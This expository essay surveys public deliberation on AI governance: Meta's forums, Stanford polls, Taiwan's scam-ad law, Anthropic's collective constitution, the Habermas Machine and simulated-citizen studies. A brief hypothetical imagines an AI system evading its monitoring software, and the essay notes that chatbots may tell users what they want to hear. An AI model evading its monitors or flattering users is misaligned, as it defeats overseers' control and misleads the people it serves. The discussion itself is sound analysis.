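Meta held its first forum in 2022, on bullying and harassment in virtual reality. It held a second in October 2023, where people in four countries discussed how AI chatbots should behave.

Both the participants in the 2023 forum and a control group rated most proposals from 0 to 10. Two proposals concerned whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to improve its replies. The last column for each proposal gives the participants' change minus the controls' change.

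| | Without telling the user: before | After | Minus controls | User is told and can delete the history: before | After | Minus controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.15 | 7.95 | 8.27 | +0.57 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.46 | 7.60 | 7.84 | +0.33 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.49 | 7.32 | 8.15 | +0.99 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.60 | 6.98 | 7.50 | +0.51 |

Participants in every country turned against secret use of their conversations. In Brazil, the controls' ratings rose slightly, so the forum probably caused the whole fall in participants' ratings. In Germany, the controls' ratings fell by about 0.45 points without any discussion, half as much as the participants' did, so the effect of the discussions would have looked about twice as large without a control group. Neither German difference in the table is statistically significant.

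Of the 144 comparisons with the controls (36 proposals in each of four countries), 30 were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. The forum therefore changed some opinions but left most roughly where they were. Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion that doesn't change after people hear the opposing arguments is also worth reporting.

Some of the 30 results are hard to interpret. One proposal would let people use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person. Compared with the controls, support fell by 0.73 points in Brazil and rose by 0.45 in Germany. But the German participants' ratings actually fell by about 0.1. The apparent rise occurred because the German controls' ratings fell further, by 0.57, and nobody knows why.

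Participants did not always ask for more protection. The share of American participants who wanted a chatbot to state in every reply that it was a bot fell from 34% before the forum to 19% afterwards, and more people preferred an occasional reminder or a single notice at registration.

Because participants rated each proposal separately, they could favour proposals that were in tension with each other. After deliberation, 70.6% of participants in the United States favoured letting chatbots use people's online activity, with permission, to personalise replies, while 64.6% favoured giving priority to standardised replies that do not rely on user data. At least 35% must therefore have favoured both. Chang and colleagues conclude that people wanted personalisation to be an option rather than the default. That is a sensible reading, but a company choosing between the two designs would learn more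 by asking participants to rank them.

By the end, the share of participants who considered AI's impact positive had also risen in all four countries, by 4 to 9 percentage points, and the share who had used a chatbot had risen by 7 to 12. These are before-and-after figures that don't subtract the change in the control groups. If the forum caused the increases, Meta benefited whether or not it took anyone's advice, because it offers its own chatbot and gains when more people use it.

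A slanted briefing may have caused the warmer views, but people may also have learned what the technology does. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a deliberative poll, with a control group, on whether governments should use AI to relocate refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive of using AI overall after learning about these cases, none of which was a chatbot company's product.

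Meta held another forum on generative AI in 2024. It has also consulted 300 Americans and 250 Indians about privacy and user controls on wearable AI devices, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues for such events by warning that competition and profit may lead companies to overlook how ordinary people see ethical problems. Those pressures could also lead a company to disregard a forum's results.

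It is unclear whether any of these forums changed a Meta product. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who has urged Meta to make the forums permanent, calls those on AI "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" in her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Even if Meta now lets users delete their chat histories, as participants wanted, privacy law and competition from other chatbots would explain the change equally well. Meta could make its forums easier to assess by publishing its plans beforehand and then announcing which plans it had changed.

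### Six companies ask about AI agents

In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a single forum for Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere. Its 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as making a purchase. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing, and some of them also answered participants' questions.

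Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* found that participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk work but wary of using them for complicated medical or financial tasks. They were more open to these tasks if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before finishing. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred agents adapted to their culture, as long as the agent asked about their preferences instead of guessing from their location or language.

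The approval step would reassure people, but it protects them only if they can tell whether the agent has made a mistake. People are much less likely to spot a bad choice of pension fund than a wrong pizza order, and financial tasks were among those that worried participants most.

A company that adds an approval step by itself may lose customers to a rival whose agent is quicker. Involving several companies helps because a shared finding gives all six a reason to add the step together, though nothing obliges them to. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* quotes Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, who said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which is praise for what Cohere was already doing. Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary mentions any company changing a product. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said that more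 companies would join another forum in 2026, with a broader agenda.

### A poll on Colorado's AI law

A month before the agents forum, the same lab held a deliberative poll on a law Colorado passed in 2024 to regulate AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care. The lab invited people from across the country as well as from Colorado because most other states were considering AI bills of their own.

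| | Participants | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 202 | 273 |
| Colorado | 52 | 67 |

These figures come from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The participants discussed consumers' rights and how to divide legal responsibility between the developers of a system and the businesses and public bodies that use it. A sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so Colorado's legislators could learn little from it about opinion in their own state unless nearly everyone agreed. The national sample is large enough to detect big shifts, but it includes people from other states, who have no say over Colorado law.

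By then, legislators had postponed the law's effective date from February 2026 to 30 June, as GovTech reports. The Trump administration had criticised the law, and TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* adds that some people blamed it for slowing the growth of the state's AI sector.

In March 2026, a working group appointed by the governor, which included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce, agreed unanimously on a replacement framework. Developers would have to describe a system's intended use and limitations to deployers, deployers would have to tell consumers when AI played a part in a decision, and each would be liable according to its role in whatever went wrong. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reports the views of legislators and a technology trade association but does not mention the deliberative poll.

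The group's framework and the poll both covered consumer notices and liability. That overlap is weak evidence that the poll had any influence, because the 2024 law had already put both subjects on the agenda. The working group's members, who could refuse to agree, were a more obvious influence on the revision.

### Taiwan, Belgium and Britain

Taiwan's government was quicker to turn a deliberation into law. In 2024, scammers were using advertisements with AI-generated images of celebrities to defraud people online. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do. It chose 447 of the volunteers to match the population, according to Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. They met online in 44 groups of about ten.

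The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists the event as a deliberative poll, but, unusually, each group had to find proposals that everyone in it could live with, and only those went further. Tang says this kept the most drastic proposals from getting beyond a single table.

The rule gives every participant a veto. If 5% of people would never accept a proposal, the chance that a random group of ten contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the proposal could survive in about 26 of the 44 groups. If 20% would never accept it, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and it could survive in only about five. A proposal with 80% support would fail in most groups unless its supporters could win over the objectors. The rule helps produce a programme that few people hate, but it favours the status quo, as unanimity rules generally do.

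The resulting measures were still fairly tough on social media companies. Participants wanted the companies to label unsigned advertisements as probable scams and to reimburse victims of fraudulent ones for their losses. They also wanted the government to slow the services of companies that refused to comply. About 85% of participants agreed with the package, and parliament passed a law with support from several parties.

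Taiwan's case had advantages that most AI questions lack. The harm was already visible, hardly anyone favoured fraud, and the minister responsible had asked for the advice. The sample may also not have represented the population well, because only about one in 450 people who received a message took part, and those who had lost money to a scam may have been more willing to reply.

Belgium's government convened a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends and wrote messages for European leaders. Negotiators had already settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence most of the law, but it could still address how governments applied the Act.

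Britain's People's Panel on AI was even smaller, with 11 members of the public. The campaign organisation Connected by Data brought them together in November 2023, in the week of the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They attended talks at a fringe programme outside the summit and then wrote recommendations. A panel of this size can raise concerns that experts have missed, but it can't reliably estimate how many other people share them.

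### Anthropic's collective constitution

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, trains its models partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to see what would happen if the public supplied the principles. About 1,000 Americans voted online on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass, and add statements for others to vote on.

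This was mostly aggregation. Participants saw each other's statements, but they had no briefing and could not question experts or ask each other why they disagreed. Their votes recorded opinions they already held or formed in the few seconds it takes to read a sentence.

The aggregation rule was more sophisticated than a simple majority, however. The voting software, Polis, sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike, and the organisers looked for statements with support in every group. One way to score this is to multiply the groups' levels of support. Suppose there are two groups of equal size:

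| | Support in group 1 | Support in group 2 | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.27 |
| Statement B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The two statements tie on a simple count, but B has the higher product because neither group mostly rejects it. Using the product finds common ground that already exists, while deliberation might create some, or reveal that people who agreed on a statement meant different things by it.

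Anthropic trained one model on principles from the public and compared it with another trained on the company's own principles. Landemore reports that the publicly sourced model was less biased in some areas, and takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. But the comparison involves only two sets of principles, so it suggests that these particular principles reduced bias. Anthropic's staff might have achieved the same result by writing similar ones. People's right to a say is a stronger reason to consult the public than a model's test score.

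Anthropic did not continue with the method. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the constitution that the company published in January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and the model itself. In 2025, Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for. Participants spoke only to the interviewer, not to each other.

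In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from almost 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

### A global consultation in three stages

Landemore has wanted something larger for several years. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, already made the case for putting randomly chosen citizens in charge of governing AI. Landemore still thinks the ideal would be in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading to a global one. But AI may become far more powerful before anyone could organise that, so the August 2026 essay proposes a faster process in three stages:

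1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Language models turn the answers into a draft constitution within months, with regional differences left visible.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, in groups run by AI facilitators, and correct both the recommendations and the reasons that the models gave for them.
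3. Local and national citizens' assemblies take up the main issues, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, then approves, amends or replaces the earlier drafts.

If time runs out, the results of the completed stages will still be available. Landemore acknowledges that the answers in the first stage would come from an unrepresentative part of humanity, and that the companies would control the models that summarise them. Those models are also biased. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that some models gave more secular or individualist answers than any of the societies surveyed. Using several models together might produce a record of their disagreements for outsiders to inspect, but a few companies would still own all the models.

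Landemore responds to the first weakness by noting that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. The comparison also counts against her answer, since women in many countries waited more than a century for the correction. It also matters who would hold power while the first draft was in force.

The first stage is also the least deliberative. Each person would talk privately with a chatbot and a model would combine the results, which is closer to a poll than to a mini-public. Its size would not make it accurate. In Britain's debate on GM crops, the thousands of people who filled in open questionnaires were much more hostile to the technology than people in a national survey. Chatbot users are also unrepresentative in at least one relevant way, since they have chosen to use AI. A random sample of a few thousand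 people, with some effort to reach those who avoid AI, would give a better estimate at a fraction of the cost, so the argument for asking hundreds of millions has to be that people value being asked.

### An assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that companies should slow the development of the most advanced AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang try to explain why the companies don't simply slow down, and propose a citizens' assembly as part of the solution.

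They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose the benefits to an AI company look like this:

| | All the others slow down | At least one keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company keeps racing | 3 | 3 |

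The company does best if everybody slows down, but it should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that all the others will, because 0.75 × 4 = 3. If four rivals are each 90% likely to slow down and decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁴, or 66%. So the company keeps racing, although everyone would prefer a slowdown and each of them is probably willing. If each rival is 95% likely to slow down, the chance rises to 81% and the company slows down too.

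A small increase in trust can therefore change the outcome. Landemore and Tang argue that for this, companies and governments need a way to verify that others are keeping their word and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators whom the companies choose, and who apply limits the companies set, could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want an assembly that reflects the world's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

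Their argument depends on the 3 in the lower left of the table. If a company or government thinks that racing ahead while the others wait is worth 5, it will race whatever they do, and assurances that they will wait won't change that. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang say the AI race is different because a reckless lead could ruin the leader too, but people who doubt that danger may value the lead much more highly. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes an official at the US Federal Trade Commission who prefers winning to cooperating: "We need to win this SI race absolutely" (SI stands for superintelligence).

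An assembly could help to change such views by making it harder for leaders to claim that their people want a race. It is less suited to finding out whether a company has secretly trained a larger model, which is a job for inspectors with access to data centres. An assembly could question the inspectors in public and judge whether they were independent, but a rival government would still have to believe them.

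Governments might also reject the assembly's membership. If organisers drew 100 people in proportion to population, about 17 would come from China and four from the United States. The US government would be unlikely to let such a body decide how fast American companies develop AI, and some members might not feel free to contradict their own governments.

### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

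A third proposal would give citizens less power and already has organised support. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international decisions on AI. Connected by Data, which organised the British panel, is its interim secretariat. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

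The campaign published a white paper in July 2026, during a round of meetings in Geneva, and then sent recommendations for the next session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* gives the white paper's main argument, that the use and regulation of AI will lack legitimacy and may provoke a backlash unless the people affected can shape the decisions. The track would bring local assemblies' conclusions to international meetings and recruit local people as allies for reform.

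Local assemblies suit questions such as whether a town should accept a data centre or a school should use AI tutors, because members know the local circumstances better than diplomats do. It is less clear how the UN would combine hundreds of local reports. Assemblies that volunteer won't be a representative sample of communities, and whoever summarises their conclusions will have considerable influence over what diplomats hear. The UN's dialogue also has no power to bind governments or companies.

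### Speed and technical knowledge

All these proposals face the objection that AI changes too fast for them. A citizens' assembly usually takes months, and AI companies can release several new models in that time. Landemore accepts this objection, so the three-stage plan starts with the quickest method rather than the best one.

The opinions participants formed in Meta's 2023 forum may now be out of date, even on questions that have changed little, such as whether a chatbot should use people's conversations without telling them. About 40% of the participants had never used a chatbot, and people who have since spent years with one might answer differently.

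Critics also doubt that randomly chosen people can learn enough about the technology. One reply is to give assemblies only the tasks that suit them. Suppose an AI system at a large company gets around the software that monitors it. The work could be divided like this:

- Before anything goes wrong, an assembly decides how much risk people should have to bear, and for what benefits. It also sets limits on what officials may do in an emergency.
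- During the incident, engineers find out what happened, and officials act quickly within those limits.
- Afterwards, an assembly reviews whether the company and the officials behaved as they should have.

An assembly would be bad at the middle task because it would take too long and lack the expertise, and disclosing the details might help someone repeat the incident. The other two tasks depend on value judgements, on which engineers have no special authority. Setting limits in advance also lets officials respond within hours without inventing their own powers as they go.

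This division is sensible, but facts and values are hard to separate. People may accept a one-in-a-million risk of disaster and refuse a one-in-a-hundred risk, and experts disagree about which of these they face. An assembly that hears only the lower figure will set a looser limit. Members who review an incident will depend on the engineers' account of it, and some of those engineers may work for the company under review. The members would need independent experts and the right to demand documents, which none of the company forums gave participants. Limits written in advance may also not fit an incident that nobody foresaw.

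### Who chooses the questions

Meta selected the four countries for its 2023 forum, and Chang and colleagues describe them as having large numbers of Meta users. The proposals fell under twelve questions, such as how human a chatbot should seem and whether it should discuss offensive topics. All twelve concerned how chatbots should behave towards their users, and none covered how quickly companies should develop AI, what data they may train it on or who should regulate them.

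Stanford's safeguards, such as balanced briefings and private questionnaires, can produce sound answers, but they don't stop a sponsor from choosing the questions that suit it. Mongolia had a similar problem when the ruling party chose the themes of the constitutional poll, except that voters there could at least remove the party.

Taiwan's organisers reduced the problem by asking the public for ideas before the discussions began. A company could do the same, or it could let an independent body set the agenda and promise to pay for the event whatever topics that body chooses. Landemore similarly suggests that the UN convene the final global assembly, so that a process started by technology companies does not end up belonging to them.

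### Advice that nobody has to take

Very few people currently make the decisions about AI that matter most. In late September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies met President Trump and signed a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. Three of the companies are also setting up an industry body to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, but Austin notes that, unlike that organisation, it would have no government agency supervising it.

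Austin also cites polls in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI, 63% wanted a pause to allow for safeguards, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. These figures are awkward for the companies, and also for advocates of assemblies, because leaders who can disregard 86% of the public can also disregard an assembly of 100 people. Leaders may lack a reason to listen to the public rather than information about what it thinks.

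Deliberation could still help address the difficult questions that the polls leave open. The 86% didn't say how much delay they would accept, or whether they would accept it if Chinese companies carried on. An assembly could work through those conditions and produce a proposal specific enough for a legislature to adopt. The French convention suggests that governments respond better to detailed proposals. But someone with legal power would have to support the process, as Taiwan's digital minister did.

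Landemore expects a global AI constitution to gain force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments and campaigners cite it, and states that flout it lose some standing. Landemore adds that those who refused to take part could be shut out of joint safety research or favourable deals on computer chips. Only the governments and companies that control the research and the chips could impose these real penalties.

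## AI mediators, simulated citizens and chatbots compared with deliberation

Landemore's plan for a global consultation relies on language models to turn hundreds of millions of answers into a draft constitution. Researchers have tested a much smaller version, in which software writes joint statements for groups of about five people. Others have replaced the participants with software, or compared a private chatbot conversation with a deliberative poll.

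### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, to write statements that the members of a group would be willing to endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how a group deals with a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, on average 65 words long.
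2. A language model drafts many candidate statements that combine these opinions.
3. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule and shows the group the statements that did best.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
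6. The software drafts new statements that take account of the critiques and puts them through the same simulated election. The members rank the results, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. The members never talk to each other, which is called caucus mediation. Stanford's automated moderator, by contrast, lets participants discuss the issue with one another, as they did in the deliberative polls in six middle-income countries described in *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*.

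The Habermas Machine is therefore partly a system for aggregating preferences, and the preferences it aggregates in steps 3 and 4 are predictions. The DeepMind team chose the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs, keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, and can find a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method uses only rankings, so Arrow's theorem still applies to it.

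Unlike an ordinary election, a simulated one can choose the wrong statement because the model mispredicts members' preferences. Suppose three members would prefer statement A and two statement B, and the model predicts each person's preference correctly three times out of four. If its errors are independent, A wins the simulated election only about 62% of the time. Members can't correct the mistake in their own vote if they never see A.

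### What the 2024 experiments found

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In one, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and paid them a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

This is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators and had no chance to revise their statements after hearing critiques. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105 for the human mediators, but participants' stronger endorsement of them held after the researchers adjusted for length.

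A separate set of 155 readers found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. According to the article's opening summary, outside judges also rated them higher for perceived fairness. But the 155 readers saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques seem to have helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time, depending on the experiment. To test whether they liked it simply because they had put more work into it, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that hadn't seen the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't.

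Groups also agreed more after sessions with the machine, but not after people exchanged opinions directly without a mediator. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. They replicated the main results with a demographically representative sample, which they called a virtual citizens' assembly.

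Support for the majority position tended to grow, which could mean that people found its arguments convincing or that they conformed. Writing in private protects people from others' disapproval, but they can still see roughly where the group stands from a statement that combines everyone's opinions. The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the size of each group, and its revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional weight.

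### From five people to a thousand

The machine produces a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. That is a small advantage in a group of five, but no human mediator could do the job for a thousand people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues considered whether the machine could resolve Fishkin's trilemma by working at that scale in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (January 2026).

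The experiments with AI mediators covered groups of at most five people, which is a reason for caution about using them with much larger groups. A statement that has to please a thousand people may be short and bland, and nobody could easily check whether the software had invented some of the opinions behind it. One proposal is to have the software find common ground first at 100 tables of ten people, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Anyone could then inspect the statements at each stage.

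Working in stages makes the process easier to check, but it could hide minority views. A view held by one person in ten would have about one supporter per table. If every table's statement omitted that view, it would disappear at the first stage even though 100 people held it.

Even in a small group, the predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble explaining their views, which would give them less influence over the statements. People can also exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement towards them. Tessler and colleagues don't yet know how well exaggerating would work, or whether participants would remain sincere if a real decision depended on the result. The original experiments also weren't designed to improve the information people used, so a participant who began with a false belief about the voting age might not have seen anything that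 corrected it.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has doubts about machines that generate consensus. The main objection, as Zaghouani (2026) summarises it in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, is that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people are supposed to work out their own views by communicating with each other. Volpe reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, and as not wanting organisers to design discussions around reaching it.

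In the tuition example, supporters of free tuition and supporters of cheaper loans could both endorse a statement that everyone should be able to afford college. The machine would score well, but neither side would have had to answer the other's arguments, and they would still disagree about what the government should do.

Other critics object to the assumptions behind the design. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy built into the machine, and a post in Communications of the ACM calls the idea of deliberation behind it too simple. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) warns against treating a political problem as a technical one.

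The DeepMind team replies that the statements are only proposals, which people can criticise or reject. The same software could write "the group agrees on this but disagrees on that", which would give a later discussion its agenda. This is a good answer to the complaint that the machine hides disagreement, but it doesn't address the complaint that participants never respond to each other. By Fishkin and Luskin's criteria, the sessions fell some way short of deliberation, since participants had no briefing and met opposing arguments only through the machine's summary. Unlike respondents to an ordinary poll, though, they could object to the wording in their own words.

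Zaghouani proposes letting participants trace each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it and challenge any clause that misrepresents them. In this untested proposal, the software would check whether a contribution influenced a clause by removing the contribution and rewriting the statement. If fifty people make the same point, removing any one of their contributions may change nothing, so the software would have to remove all fifty together to detect their influence.

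### Simulated citizens and South Korea's reactors

The Habermas Machine needs people to write opinions and critiques. A cheaper alternative is to give language models descriptions of citizens, let them debate, and use the result to predict what the public would think. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with six language models.

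The first test was whether simulated people hold the same opinions as real ones. The language model GPT-6-sol received 640 descriptions of Koreans and answered eight policy questions from national surveys. Its answers differed from the survey results for demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. Where real groups differed, such as men and women or young and old people, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51.

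The simulated people were also too alike. Two simulated people with the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of answers almost half the time, compared with 4 to 8% of the time for two real people.

The researchers then put the agents in groups of six for three rounds of debate. The agents responded to each other and gave reasons, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. But when the agents wrote the same number of turns without seeing anyone else's, the groups' final positions were nearly the same in five of the six models. Groups in which no agent changed its position scored at least as well as the others on most measures of discussion quality. A transcript can therefore look like good deliberation even if the exchange of arguments had little effect on the outcome.

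For a comparison with real deliberation, Jang and colleagues used the 2017 poll on the Shin-Kori reactors. They built 498 agents from the records of real people in the first survey, giving each the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in 83 groups. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side:

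| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |
| Lowest of the six models | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Highest of the six models | 89.0 | 63.3 | 49.1 | 48.6 |

In five of the six models, the agents' initial views differed significantly from those of the real panel. Information made the panel slightly more favourable to the reactors, but it made the agents less favourable in five models. After the debate, a majority of agents in all six models supported stopping construction, the opposite of the real panel's result. In four of the six, agents that reasoned alone finished closer to the real panel than agents that debated.

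All six models gave the real poll's result correctly when asked directly. Using a fictional name for the plant brought none of them more than two points closer to the panel, so recall of the real result doesn't explain the mismatch.

Another test showed that the agents responded little to each other. Jang and colleagues gave every agent the same argument against its position but varied the stated source. When the argument was attributed to the agent itself, 81 to 93% switched sides. In every model, fewer switched when it was attributed to another participant than when no source was given.

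The simulation was much simpler than the real three-day forum, which had experts and moderators, and the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. A richer simulation might do better, but improving the debate wouldn't be enough because the first failure came before any discussion. Jang and colleagues think simulated debates may be more useful for finding arguments that organisers have missed. The agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave during a debate, though nobody has yet checked whether real people would give the same ones.

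### AI representatives

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website where each AI agent, unlike a simulated citizen, represents a particular person who can correct it. They launched the site to study how such delegation works in practice. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion on the user's behalf, propose joint statements and rank other agents' statements. The software picks a winner using the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever an agent joins or a user makes a correction.

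By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled each other more than opinions written after an interview on the topic, although only 33 of the opinions compared came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The models may have been filling gaps in the notes with their own default views.

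Users can edit anything their agent writes, and a weekly email asks them to review something it has done. But of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, or they may not have checked, in which case being able to edit their agent's writing gives them little control over it.

Low and colleagues also tested whether a statement can be both representative and specific enough to act on. They compared the site's own method with a single request to a model to write something specific, using ten deliberations and two language models as judges. They measured representativeness as the percentage of decisive comparisons in which the judge rated a statement as suiting an agent better than a standard summary did.

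| | Representativeness, GPT judge | Representativeness, Claude judge | Specificity out of 5, GPT judge | Specificity out of 5, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's method | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Request for a specific statement | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

They conclude that the two aims conflict, since a statement that names a policy and a deadline will lose some supporters. That is plausible, but the size of the conflict depends on which judge rates the statements. The Claude judge rated the specific statement as almost as representative. Asking users to rate the statements would be a better test.

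The larger difficulty is that the agents read the other users' opinions, but the users themselves may never see them. Low and colleagues consider it an open question whether such a system can change people's preferences or only aggregate them. A user might change her mind after reading the winning statement, but the site can't distinguish that from her correcting her agent's mistake.

### Whether chatbots change minds as deliberation does

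Many people already discuss politics with chatbots, and these conversations can change their opinions. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose using deliberative polls as the standard for judging this influence. They argue that there is less reason to worry about manipulation if a chatbot moves people's opinions in the same direction as balanced discussion would.

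The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls: Meta's 2023 forum and three rounds of America in One Room. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the chatbot, for about ten minutes on average. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

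Individual answers on the America in One Room proposals differed by an average of 0.94 points between the two surveys, and those on Meta's proposals by 1.30. Some of this change is probably the ordinary instability in survey answers that Converse found. Proposals whose average support rose in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support on average after chatbot conversations, and the association was statistically significant for both America in One Room (p = 0.02) and Meta (p = 0.01).

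These p-values suggest that the association isn't due to chance, but they don't measure how strong it is. Hewitt and colleagues show the strength only in charts and give no correlation coefficient in the text. They add that random error in both sets of results would make the association look weaker than it is.

People who talked about travel showed no significant association, so answering the questions twice or using a chatbot probably doesn't explain the result. This check is less sensitive than the main test because the travel group was a third as large.

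Even a strong association wouldn't mean that chatbots and deliberative polls change minds in the same way. Suppose both reduce support for free tuition by one point. The poll's participants may have questioned economists about the budget, while the chatbot may have exaggerated the cost or left out the arguments in favour. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in their blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that models could move people in the "right" direction for the wrong reasons.

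There is some evidence that the processes differ. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but was essentially unchanged (0.03 points wider) after the chatbot conversations. The spread of individual opinions also fell in the polls and rose after the conversations, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tell users what they want to hear. Chatbot users also don't have to face a person who disagrees, which may matter because the warmer feelings between parties in America in One Room probably came partly from contact.

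The benchmark also assumes that the polls moved people for good reasons. If a briefing was slanted, its effect would become part of the standard, and a chatbot that corrected the slant would score worse. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore don't want companies to train models to match the polls. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning sign and also recommend other tests, such as whether conversations leave people with more accurate beliefs.

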